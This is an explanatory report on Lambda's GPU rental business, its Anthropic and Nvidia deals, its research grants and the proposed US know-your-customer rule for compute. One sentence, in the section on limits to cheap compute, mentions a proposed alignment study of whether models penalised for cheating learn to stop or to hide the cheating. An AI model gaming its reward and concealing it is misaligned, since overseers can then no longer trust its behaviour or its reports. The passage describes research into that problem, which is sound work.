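# Lambda: GPU Rental for AI Researchers and the Regulation of Computing Power

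## Lambda's business and its $35 billion contract with Anthropic

Lambda, formerly Lambda Labs, is an American company that rents out computers for training and running AI models. The computers run on GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work, and Lambda buys all of its GPUs from Nvidia, the leading maker. Cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs are known in the industry as "neoclouds", to distinguish them from companies like Amazon and Microsoft, which sell a much wider range of computing services. Lambda became known among academics, independent researchers and small firms, who could rent a machine cheaply and without a sales negotiation. By the autumn of 2026, one customer, the AI developer Anthropic, accounted for about 70% of the work Lambda had under contract.

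Twin brothers, Stephen and Michael Balaban, founded the company in 2012 after studying computer science at the University of Michigan, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese press report on its finances. The founding story is that they ran an image app whose computing bill from Amazon reached about $40,000 a month, and bought their own machines to escape it. They then sold such machines to other people, as workstations and servers for AI research, and later opened a cloud service. The cloud overtook the hardware in mid-2024, when it brought in about $250 million a year against $150 million, by the estimate in Sacra's *Lambda's IPO*. (Sacra researches private companies.)

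Lambda no longer sells hardware. In mid-August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) still listed Lambda's products as including developer workstations and a server for up to eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, but Lambda wound down hardware sales soon afterwards. A month after that, according to Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda*, it also withdrew its chat assistant and a service that ran ready-made models for customers, to keep its GPUs for multi-year contracts. The hardware exit fits the same plan. As a side effect, it also matters for export controls, because a company keeps possession of machines that it rents out instead of selling. In May 2026, Michel Combes, an experienced corporate executive, replaced Stephen Balaban as chief executive, and Balaban became chief technology officer.

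### Why AI work needs GPUs, and how people rent them

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To run it, a computer multiplies tables of these numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated independently. An ordinary processor has a few dozen fast cores and calculates a few entries at a time, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units and calculates many at once. Training takes much more computation, because the computer must repeatedly run the model on pieces of text, measure the error and adjust every number slightly.

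AI researchers call computing power "compute" and often measure it in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per number in the model per word-piece of training text. A modest model with 7 billion numbers, trained on a trillion word-pieces, therefore takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, so one chip would need more than three years to do the job. A cluster of 256 could finish in about five days if a fast network joined them, since the chips must keep exchanging results. Rental is priced in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour), and the job takes roughly 29,000 of them in either case.

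Most researchers cannot buy 256 GPUs for five days' work, so they rent them. Rentals differ mainly in who pays when a machine is idle. An on-demand customer starts and stops a machine at will and pays only for the time used. The provider bears the cost of idle hours, but the customer may find no machine available. A mid-term reservation, for some weeks or months, suits a team with one training run. Under a long-term contract, of a year or more, the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips, usually at a lower hourly price. The largest contracts cover unfinished data centres.

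### Why lenders favour long contracts

A neocloud has to buy its chips before it can earn money from them. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 to install, including its share of the server and network, and rents for $2.35 an hour. If it is rented around the clock, it brings in about $20,600 a year before power and staff costs, and pays for itself in just under two years. At 60% use it takes more than three years, and by then newer chips may have pushed the rental price down. On-demand customers can leave at any time, so a lender cannot tell how heavily the GPUs will be used. The GPUs are also weak collateral. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, called debt secured on depreciating hardware "an unforgiving instrument", since nobody can confidently forecast the resale value.

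Once a neocloud has signed a contract for several years, its income is known in advance, and the lender's main worry becomes whether the customer will pay. If the customer is a very large company, the neocloud can borrow on that company's credit, buy the chips, and repay the loan out of the rent.

Lambda did this twice in August 2026. In one deal, JPMorgan arranged about $1 billion of short-dated private debt for Lambda to buy GPUs that Microsoft will lease. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, interprets this as Lambda borrowing against Microsoft's willingness to keep paying, while Microsoft gets the compute without the debt. The loan relies on a multi-year agreement, worth several billion dollars, under which Lambda deploys tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft.

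The other loan paid for chips and equipment under a contract with Nvidia. *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026), again following Bloomberg, reported nearly $2 billion of demand from lenders before the sale formally opened. Lambda then priced the loan at $926 million, with an investment-grade rating. In a statement quoted in w.media's *Lambda lining up US$ 3 billion funding ahead of possible IPO*, Combes credited "the strength of our customer commitments", among other things. Lambda had lost about $175 million over twelve months, by Sacra's 2025 figures, so the rating is hard to explain without its customers.

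| Date | Money raised | Amount | Valuation, or contract behind the loan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Shares, with Nvidia among the buyers | $480 million | $2.5 billion | 东方财富网; Sacra |
| November 2025 | Shares | Over $1.5 billion | $5.9 billion, new money included | Sacra |
| August 2026 | Secured term loan | $926 million | Nvidia contract | w.media; Dina |
| August 2026 | Private short-dated debt | About $1 billion | Microsoft lease | Stanciuc |
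| October 2026 | Shares (talks under way) | Up to $4 billion | $14.5 billion before new money | 东方财富网 |

Nvidia owns part of Lambda, supplies every chip Lambda runs, and rents some of those chips back for its own researchers. Dina called Nvidia Lambda's largest customer in August 2026, but that ranking goes back to reports from September 2025. Weinberg, Holmes and colleagues had already described it in the past tense ("was recently") in *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Provider Lambda in Talks to Raise $350 Million*.

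Reports also disagree about what Nvidia rents. Dina gives 18,000 servers, with 10,000 rented for $1.3 billion over four years and 8,000 more for $200 million. Sacra gives 18,000 GPUs, which fits the price much better. The larger contract comes to about $3.71 per unit per hour, a believable rent for one recent GPU. A server normally holds eight GPUs, so if the units were servers, each GPU would rent for 46 cents an hour, far below the market rate. The smaller contract is harder to check because the reports give it no separate term. Over four years it would come to 71 cents per unit per hour, which suggests older chips, a shorter term or both.

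Critics call such arrangements circular because Nvidia's money helps a customer buy Nvidia's chips, and the sale then counts as demand. The Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, warned in June 2026 that the terms of such deals are usually poorly disclosed and carry "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". Defenders say a supplier can safely own shares in its customers as long as somebody really wants the product. Lambda does have customers outside the circle, such as the trading firm Hudson River Trading, but its largest contract is with a company well inside it.

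### The Anthropic contract

News of the agreement came out on 31 August 2026. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) cited a source close to the deal, who said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would pay Lambda about $35 billion for computing capacity at a data centre in Nueces County, Texas. The term is six years, according to the AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. The contract would average nearly $6 billion a year, compared with Lambda's annualized revenue of about $500 million in the spring of 2025.

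Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into data centres, is building the site. Nvidia leases it from Hut 8, and Lambda pays Nvidia an undisclosed sum for access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by AFP. Nvidia also supplies the chips and is a shareholder in both Lambda and Anthropic.

Lambda needed someone else's credit because of the size and length of the commitments involved. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* puts the capacity at 350 megawatts. The Information quotes an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion to build and equip. On that estimate, 350 megawatts would cost up to $17.5 billion, more than investors thought Lambda was worth in October. In July, Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease, worth $19.6 billion over its base term, to an investment-grade tenant it did not name. According to Reuters'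 *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026), the Financial Times identified the tenant as Nvidia and put its leases at the site at up to $50 billion. If that lease covers the buildings Anthropic will use, Nvidia has promised to pay rent for nine years after Anthropic's contract ends, a promise that a landlord's bank would be unlikely to accept from Lambda.

Lambda's order book, the value of work under contract but not yet delivered, grew from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, and the Anthropic contract is about equal to the increase. The October share sale valued Lambda at more than twice its valuation of eleven months before, and the company plans a stock market listing for 2027. According to 东方财富网's report, the new valuation may depend largely on Anthropic's ability to keep paying.

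The first trouble with the contract came when Lambda missed a deadline. In a filing of 10 November, made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that this gave it the right to cancel the contract, now put at $34.9 billion, but that it had no present intention of doing so. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) describes a failure to finish the data centre in time, while the technology analyst Nick Patience describes a missed lease deadline. Patience's account is more plausible, since the deal was barely ten weeks old and a site of this size takes far longer to build.

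Lambda has much more at stake in the contract than Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion, so Lambda's share is about 4%. If Anthropic cancelled, Lambda's order book would fall back to roughly its June level. Many of Anthropic's other commitments are also uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion that either side might end or that depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. A long contract is good security for a loan only while the provider delivers on time, and Lambda depends on a builder and a leaseholder it does not control.

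Nvidia's support has also become less certain. By October, it had backed neoclouds with more than $170 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. In mid-November, Patience reports, Nvidia described its future support as "disciplined and selective", with commitments that apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity. It is unclear whether this affects the Texas lease, but it would make a second, similar arrangement harder to get.

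### The rental shortage of 2026

Anthropic's reluctance to cancel makes sense because GPU rents were rising. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. Rents for a chip normally fall as newer models arrive, and the H100 was by then more than three years old.

The evidence for the autumn is less direct, but it points to continued scarcity. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs more than its long-term capacity and which it buys when demand exceeds that capacity. The spending helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. These figures don't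 show whether H100 rents were still rising. Meanwhile, borrowing had become expensive for the neoclouds, with the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, Lambda's larger rival, yielding around 15%.

Rising rents are a drawback of long contracts. A neocloud that signed for several years at October 2025 prices could have charged more each month if it had rented out its GPUs on demand instead. Lambda has signed long contracts anyway, presumably because it could not have borrowed the money for the chips with only hourly customers.

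Those hourly customers depend on the GPUs that Lambda has not committed to large contracts. Lambda still posts hourly prices and offers research credits, but no public source appears to show how it divides its chips. Reports on its loans and contracts give dollars, megawatts and, for Nvidia, a number of units, but not the size of the on-demand pool or whether it has shrunk since 2025. The Texas contracts are weak evidence either way, because they cover new capacity that was never available to other customers.

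## What a researcher can rent or be granted from Lambda

A researcher without a Lambda contract can rent a machine at the posted hourly price or apply for a grant. Lambda launched its research grant in December 2024, offering each recipient up to $5,000 in cloud credits and mentoring from its chief scientific officer, Chuan Li. Researchers could apply at any time, and Lambda expected to sponsor "hundreds of researchers in the coming year". It also promised compute to the visiting researchers of Nous Research, a company that develops open AI models.

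### The grant since 2024

Lambda was still offering the grant in 2026. *ICLR 2026* (2026), Lambda's post about its papers at a machine learning conference, again offers up to $5,000, here to independent researchers as credits for on-demand instances.

Typical awards may be smaller. Idle Words' *How to apply for and get compute grants (for students)*, a PhD student's April 2026 guide, describes Lambda's application as very easy but puts the credits at around $2,000. That is one student's impression, and Lambda publishes no average.

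Lambda may also have paused the grant. On a help page from July 2025, it told students and researchers that it was "currently at capacity" and was giving out no credits. This is weak evidence, because the answer concerned credits that Lambda gave case by case, did not mention the grant, and may have been out of date. If it did cover the grant, Lambda had stopped making awards about seven months into a year in which it expected to make hundreds.

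Lambda does not appear to have published the number of recipients. In October 2026, its research page, *Shaping the future of AI development*, listed five papers as "Breakthroughs backed by Lambda". Many recipients may have published nothing that Lambda wanted to display, so the list is weak evidence of the total. Even 300 full awards would come to only $1.5 million at list prices.

### Hourly prices

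On 15 October 2026, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed an H100 at $3.99 an hour in an eight-GPU machine and $4.29 on its own. In January, the same options cost $2.99 and $3.29, according to Lambda's *On-Demand Cloud*. The table shows both sets of prices, before sales tax, for a range of chips. The A6000 and A10 are smaller and suit lighter work.

| GPU | January 2026, per hour | October 2026, per hour | Rise | GPU-hours for $5,000 in October |
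|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, in an eight-GPU machine | $4.99 | $6.69 | 34% | 747 |
| H100, in an eight-GPU machine | $2.99 | $3.99 | 33% | 1,253 |
| H100, single | $3.29 | $4.29 | 30% | 1,166 |
| A100 (40 GB), single | $1.29 | $1.99 | 54% | 2,513 |
| A6000, single | $0.80 | $1.09 | 36% | 4,587 |
| A10, single | $0.75 | $1.29 | 72% | 3,876 |

Some of the steepest price rises were on the older, cheaper chips that best suit small budgets. An A100 now costs about 80% more than the $1.10 an hour Lambda once advertised on a forum for people learning machine learning.

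Amazon's cloud, AWS, is much more expensive than Lambda. Spheron, a rival GPU provider that tracks prices, reported an AWS price of about $6.88 an hour for an H100 on 12 October, which made Lambda 42% cheaper. Vast.ai, a marketplace where many owners rent out their machines, tends to be cheaper than Lambda. Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* listed H100s there for $1.87 to $3.50 an hour in February, when Lambda charged $2.99. Vast.ai's prices may have risen since, as Lambda's did, although IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) listed marketplace H100s from $1.38 in July.

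These trackers are rough guides. Alpha One Index listed Google's eight-GPU H100 machine at $3.67 per GPU-hour in February, and IntuitionLabs listed it at $11.06 in July. Market movement alone can't explain a gap that wide.

### Costs and limits beyond the hourly price

Lambda may have no machines free when a researcher needs one. In *Vast.AI is not always available, be prepared to switch providers*, a set of practical notes from before May 2024, an interpretability researcher rated Lambda's machines the most reliable of four providers' but warned that often none were free. Lambda still rents its instances first come, first served, and the shortage of 2026 has probably not made them easier to get.

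According to Lambda's *Billing*, customers also pay for idle time, because Lambda charges by the minute from launch until termination. Forgetting to switch off an eight-H100 machine for ten hours overnight would use up $319 of a grant. Terminating the machine deletes everything on it, so a researcher who wants to stop and resume later must keep files in separate storage, which Lambda bills for as long as it exists. At Lambda's example rate of $0.20 per GiB per month, 1,000 GiB (roughly a terabyte) costs $200 a month.

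Several competitors rent out idle machines at a discount but can take them back at short notice. Lambda lists no such option. In February, according to Alpha One Index, Runpod charged $1.89 for an interruptible H100 and $2.49 for an ordinary one, while AWS charged $2.50 and $3.93. Interruptible machines suit any job that regularly saves its progress.

Work that needs more than eight GPUs at once is harder to do on Lambda. The smallest cluster has 16 GPUs and a minimum term of two weeks. At $6.16 per H100-hour, that comes to about $33,000, more than six times the largest grant, and the grant credits do not cover clusters. A researcher could link several on-demand machines instead, but Lambda's help page listed a maximum speed of 10 gigabits a second between them. That is far slower than the links inside a machine, so the GPUs would spend much of the training time waiting for data.

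### What $5,000 buys

At January's price, $5,000 bought about 1,670 H100-hours, or just under nine days on an eight-GPU machine. In October it bought about 1,250 hours, or six and a half days. At October's price, a $2,000 award would pay for about two and a half days on the same machine.

The grant is enough for many fine-tuning experiments, in which a researcher trains an existing model on new examples. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, fine-tuning an open model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million word-pieces of text takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over three H100-hours. Even allowing for failed runs and inefficient code, the grant should cover a hundred or more such runs.

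For a model with 70 billion parameters, each run takes nearly 30 hours, and memory becomes the main obstacle. Ordinary training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, while eight H100s have 640. The researcher would have to leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on to it.

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, can be cheaper still. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared designs for sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity down into features people can often recognise. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders on two small open models and scored them on eight measures. Designs that scored better on the field's usual measure, which rewards reconstructing the model's activity from few features, were not reliably better at practical tasks.

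The full set of tests took about 110 minutes per autoencoder on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, after a one-time set-up of about two and a half hours. (Karvonen and colleagues also give a total of 65 minutes, which seems to leave out the slowest test.) At that speed, testing 200 autoencoders would take about 370 GPU-hours, or about $400 on a Lambda A6000.

They did not report how long training took, but it was probably affordable too. The largest autoencoders had about 300 million numbers and were trained on 500 million word-pieces, which would take roughly 40 minutes each on an H100. Running the language model to produce their input would take about another 40 minutes. Even if all 200 were that large, training would take around 260 H100-hours and cost a little over $1,000, though real code usually runs slower than this estimate assumes.

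Costs rise with the size of the model under study. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that six of the SAEBench tests took about 54 minutes per autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and 138 minutes on the 9-billion-parameter version. Those timings are for two A800s, which are GPUs similar to the A100. At Lambda's A100 price, the tests on the larger model would cost about $9 per autoencoder, so a full grant would still pay for testing several hundred.

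Training even a modest language model from scratch costs far more than one grant covers. The 7-billion-parameter model in the previous section needed about 29,000 H100-hours, which would cost $116,000 at Lambda's on-demand price, or 23 full grants. The training would take five months on a single eight-GPU machine.

### Use by AI safety researchers

SAEBench is also the clearest case of Lambda's grant supporting safety research. Karvonen thanked Lambda for a compute grant under the programme, and the project was part of MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) thanks "Llambda", presumably a misspelling, and CloudRift, another GPU cloud, for compute credits, but doesn't specify whether Lambda's credits came from the research grant.

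The other evidence is informal. Wan, a programmer trying to reproduce a paper's experiments, opened accounts with Lambda and Vast.ai on the recommendation of ARENA, a course in technical skills for AI safety. Even a cut-down version of the experiments would have taken more than nine days on Wan's laptop. The notes on GPU providers from before May 2024 show that at least one interpretability researcher knew Lambda's service well.

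This record is too thin to support an estimate of how many safety researchers use Lambda. It probably misses most of those who pay, since researchers thank donors in their papers more often than they thank suppliers.

### Other sources of research compute

Some safety researchers got their compute elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided much of the compute for *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), another study of sparse autoencoders. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), which also came out of MATS, relied on Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers Google's own AI chips.

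University researchers can get much larger awards than Lambda's. The student behind the Idle Words guide and some friends spent two to three weeks on applications and won the equivalent of more than 100,000 A100-hours. At Lambda's October price, that much time would cost about $200,000, or 40 full Lambda grants. The guide recommends time on shared supercomputers over cloud credits, which run out quickly at commercial prices. Supercomputer users have to wait in a queue, however, so credits are still useful before a deadline.

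The table compares the main routes. Details of the two US public programmes, NSF ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot (a national scheme for AI research), come from Idle Words. Nvidia's rules come from Vanderbilt University and Idle Words, Google's from its *Application guidelines*, and Amazon's from AWS.

| Route | Size of award | Who can apply | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda research grant | Up to $5,000, perhaps nearer $2,000 | Independent researchers as well as academics | Short, at any time |
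| Google Cloud research credits | $1,000 a year for PhD students; $5,000 once for faculty and postdocs | PhD students, postdocs and faculty | Short, at any time |
| AWS research credits | Up to $5,000 for students; no cap for staff | Members of accredited research institutions | Proposal for a specific project |
| Nvidia academic grant | For example, eight A100s for six months | Faculty, with PhD students on the team | Up to four pages, quarterly |
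| NAIRR pilot | Depends on the proposal | Mainly US institutions; graduate students need an adviser's letter | Three pages; a lighter start-up track takes two weeks |
| NSF ACCESS | Four tiers of supercomputer time | Mainly US institutions; graduate students can lead the two smaller tiers | From no proposal to ten pages |

Nvidia's example award is about 35,000 GPU-hours, roughly 14 times what a full Lambda grant buys on the same type of chip. Nvidia's award has more conditions. Applicants must plan to use Nvidia's models or software, and unused hours expire after six months.

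Most of the larger awards require a university post or enrolment on a degree course. Lambda's grant is therefore most useful to people who have neither, provided they live in a country that Lambda serves. Such people have few alternatives, though some fellowships help. Air Street Press describes the RAAIS Fellowship, which aimed to broaden participation in AI research and gave each fellow $5,000 in Lambda credits and $10,000 in credits from Modal, another AI cloud.

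### Does cheap rental widen access?

When it launched the grant, Lambda described its mission as making AI compute "as ubiquitous as electricity". Cheap rental makes a real difference to someone with no university cluster. By Spheron's figures, an H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 to buy in July 2026, without the server. A few hundred dollars of rented time is enough to test an idea on a small model.

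Critics can reply that this does not narrow the gap with large laboratories. Anthropic's third-quarter spending on short-term compute alone averaged $5,000 about every eight seconds. Gaps are also wide within academia. In 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants*, researchers could apply for up to $100,000 in credits through a partnership between Stanford and Google, 20 times Lambda's $5,000 maximum.

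How much this matters depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones, and SAEBench gives some reason to doubt that they do. One family of designs was clearly better at removing an unwanted association, such as a link between gender and profession, from Gemma-2-2B. That advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth of the size. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work. Even Gemma-2-2B contained too little of the relevant knowledge for most of the available tests of removing dangerous knowledge. A researcher on a small budget may therefore be unable to study some of the behaviours that matter most in the largest models.

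Some safety projects also need more compute than a small grant provides. In Manifund's funding appeal *4 different projects*, alignment researchers proposed to study whether models that receive low reward for cheating learn to stop or to hide it. The experiments used long prompts or fine-tuning on many examples, and the researchers said more compute credits would let them do much more.

Another objection is that cheap compute helps people make AI more capable as readily as it helps them make it safe. The five papers Lambda chose as "breakthroughs" support this. SAEBench is about interpretability, and another paper measures and reduces false statements about videos. The other three present a way to improve models' reasoning, a better model for representing text, and one for representing images, video and documents. Lambda's wider research in 2026 is also mixed, covering video generation and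 faster models as well as tests of whether AI systems stay within their instructions.

Researchers disagree on how far the two kinds of work can be separated. Karvonen and colleagues expect interpretability to reduce harm on balance, but accept that their findings could also speed up AI development in general. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* is more optimistic, describing such research as unlikely to add to the harms of AI progress.

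A defender of cheap rental could argue that small sums matter more to safety research because it is the smaller field. Large companies already spend billions on capabilities, so another $5,000 there changes almost nothing, while the same amount paid for a good part of what SAEBench needed. That argument seems right for grants that go to safety researchers. Whether it holds for Lambda's whole programme depends on how many safety researchers receive grants, which Lambda has not published.

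## Know-your-customer checks and the US rule proposed in 2024

Lambda does not publish a list of its customers, but to bill them it has to record which chips each one rented and for how long. These records give a rough total of the computing a customer has done, without anyone looking at the customer's code or data. Lambda can also switch the machines off.

Regulators are interested in cloud providers because a provider can limit or end a rental at any time. By contrast, a government can decide only once whether to allow a chip's export, because the seller cannot recall the chip or limit its use after it leaves the country.

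A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who a customer is, and often who owns it, before serving it. Banks are already subject to such rules, which exist mainly to stop money laundering.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress that July would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim (2023) argued against a blanket ban in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity, and proposed that providers identify their largest customers instead.

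The checks would apply only above a threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and they expected only a handful of models to exceed the threshold at first. Government and industry would review it regularly. They might lower it if better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

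The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them to FLOP, and set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer approaching the threshold would have to name its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and explain in general terms what the compute was for. The provider would check the answers against official registers. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end its access.

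Providers would keep records of large requests they granted or refused, but would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Possible signs of high risk include being on a US sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, and requesting far more compute than the leading models require.

Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. An order for thousands of GPUs also usually goes through a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance.

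It is harder to find out what a customer does with the chips. Chip-hours include experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim note that the total may be two to four times the compute used in the final training run. A customer could also claim to be running a finished model when it is actually training a new one.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud providers could play for regulators: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records of compute use, verifying customers and some of their activities, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Airlines do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

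According to the paper, providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from running a model, and estimate the compute involved, using information they mostly already have. They cannot currently check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. The paper also says that methods for classifying customers' work still need to be made robust against deliberate evasion.

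### The Commerce Department's proposal

The US rule began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for short periods and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added requirements for foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

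Commerce combined the two in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024. It covers US companies of any size that offer infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented hardware on which customers run software they choose. Lambda's cloud fits that definition.

Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. The provider would first have to find out whether the customer and every beneficial owner are "US persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. A Chilean student would therefore count as a US person while at an American university, but not at home in Santiago. If the customer and all the owners are US persons, the other identification duties would not apply.

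The provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It could choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If the customer was a company, the same checks would apply to anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it.

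The provider would also need a procedure for customers it could not verify, such as refusing or closing the account. It would have to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used and certify its programme to Commerce every year.

The proposed rule would also cover free accounts, because its definition of an IaaS product includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings". A researcher abroad who won one of Lambda's grants would presumably face the same checks as a paying customer.

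Foreign resellers, which rent capacity from a US provider and sell it on, would need their own identification programmes, and the provider would have to make sure they had them. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The training reports are the part of the proposal aimed directly at AI. A provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce about a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Deliberately ignoring signs of such a transaction would not excuse a failure to report it. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft. The proposal doesn't set a FLOP threshold, but Commerce intended to set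 one in later rules.

Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification duties if they ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse, but they would still have to report training runs. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

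### Legal status in December 2026

The rule is not in force. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The entry's summary is based on a copy from March 2025, but no final version appears to have been issued since.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to require training reports and the main basis for the duties on foreign resellers. The identity checks for foreign customers rest on Executive Order 13984, which depends on a national emergency over cyberattacks first declared in 2015. The president extended that emergency again in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore probably still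 finalise the identity checks. It might also be able to keep some checks on resellers' customers, because Executive Order 13984 covers people who sub-lease computing as well as those who lease it directly.

The closest thing to a successor to the 2024 proposal is an export-control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote rental to get around limits on chip shipments. It covers a much narrower group of customers than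 the 2024 proposal and does not appear to replace it. Providers would still find it hard to comply without finding out who owns a large customer, so some may end up doing similar checks.

### Lambda's checks compared with the proposal

Lambda already screens customers when they sign up. The table compares the checks in Lambda's *Managing billing* with the closest parts of the 2024 proposal. A VPN is a service that can hide where a user is connecting from.

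| Lambda's check | Closest part of the proposal | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card, with a refundable $10 test charge | Record the source of payment and verify the customer's identity | The charge shows that the card works, but not who is using it |
| No prepaid or debit cards | No ban, but limiting customers to "trusted methods of payment" could support an exemption | Lambda is stricter |
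| Purchases through a VPN treated as suspicious | Record IP addresses, with the date and time of each access | Lambda's check concerns the purchase, not later use of the machine |
| Purchases accepted only from listed countries | Verify foreign customers wherever they live; Commerce could restrict particular countries | Living in a listed country would not excuse a customer from verification |

These checks would help Lambda begin to comply, but they seem meant more to protect it against fraud and unpaid bills. The billing page doesn't mention identity documents or questions about who owns a corporate customer. Lambda may ask for more when it negotiates a large contract. Its cloud terms of service, which are not easy to find online, may also add conditions. It is unclear whether Lambda commented on the proposed rule.

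Lambda's list of countries whose residents can use its cloud includes the United States, Canada, Chile, the United Kingdom, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and every EU country except Romania. It omits China and Russia, but also Norway and Mexico. In July 2025, it also omitted India, even though Lambda had machines there. Lambda gives no reason for the list. The billing page presents it as one explanation for a declined card, so payment fraud or tax arrangements could account for it at least as well as export controls.

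### The burden on small researchers

One objection to KYC is that it would burden researchers who pose no risk. How serious this objection is depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ FLOP as a provisional threshold for large models. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so reaching 10²⁶ would take about 70 million GPU-hours.

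About 70 million hours of H100 time would cost roughly $210 million at $2.99 an hour, Lambda's January 2026 price for an H100 in an eight-GPU machine. At October's price of $3.99, it would cost about $280 million. The work would take four years on 2,000 GPUs, or about a month for a company with 100,000.

At January's price, a $5,000 Lambda grant bought roughly one 40,000th of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. If 10,000 researchers had pooled full grants, they would have reached only a quarter of it, well short of the 50% level for Egan and Heim's warning. A threshold many times lower would still not affect researchers on such grants, so the objection is weak against Egan and Heim's scheme.

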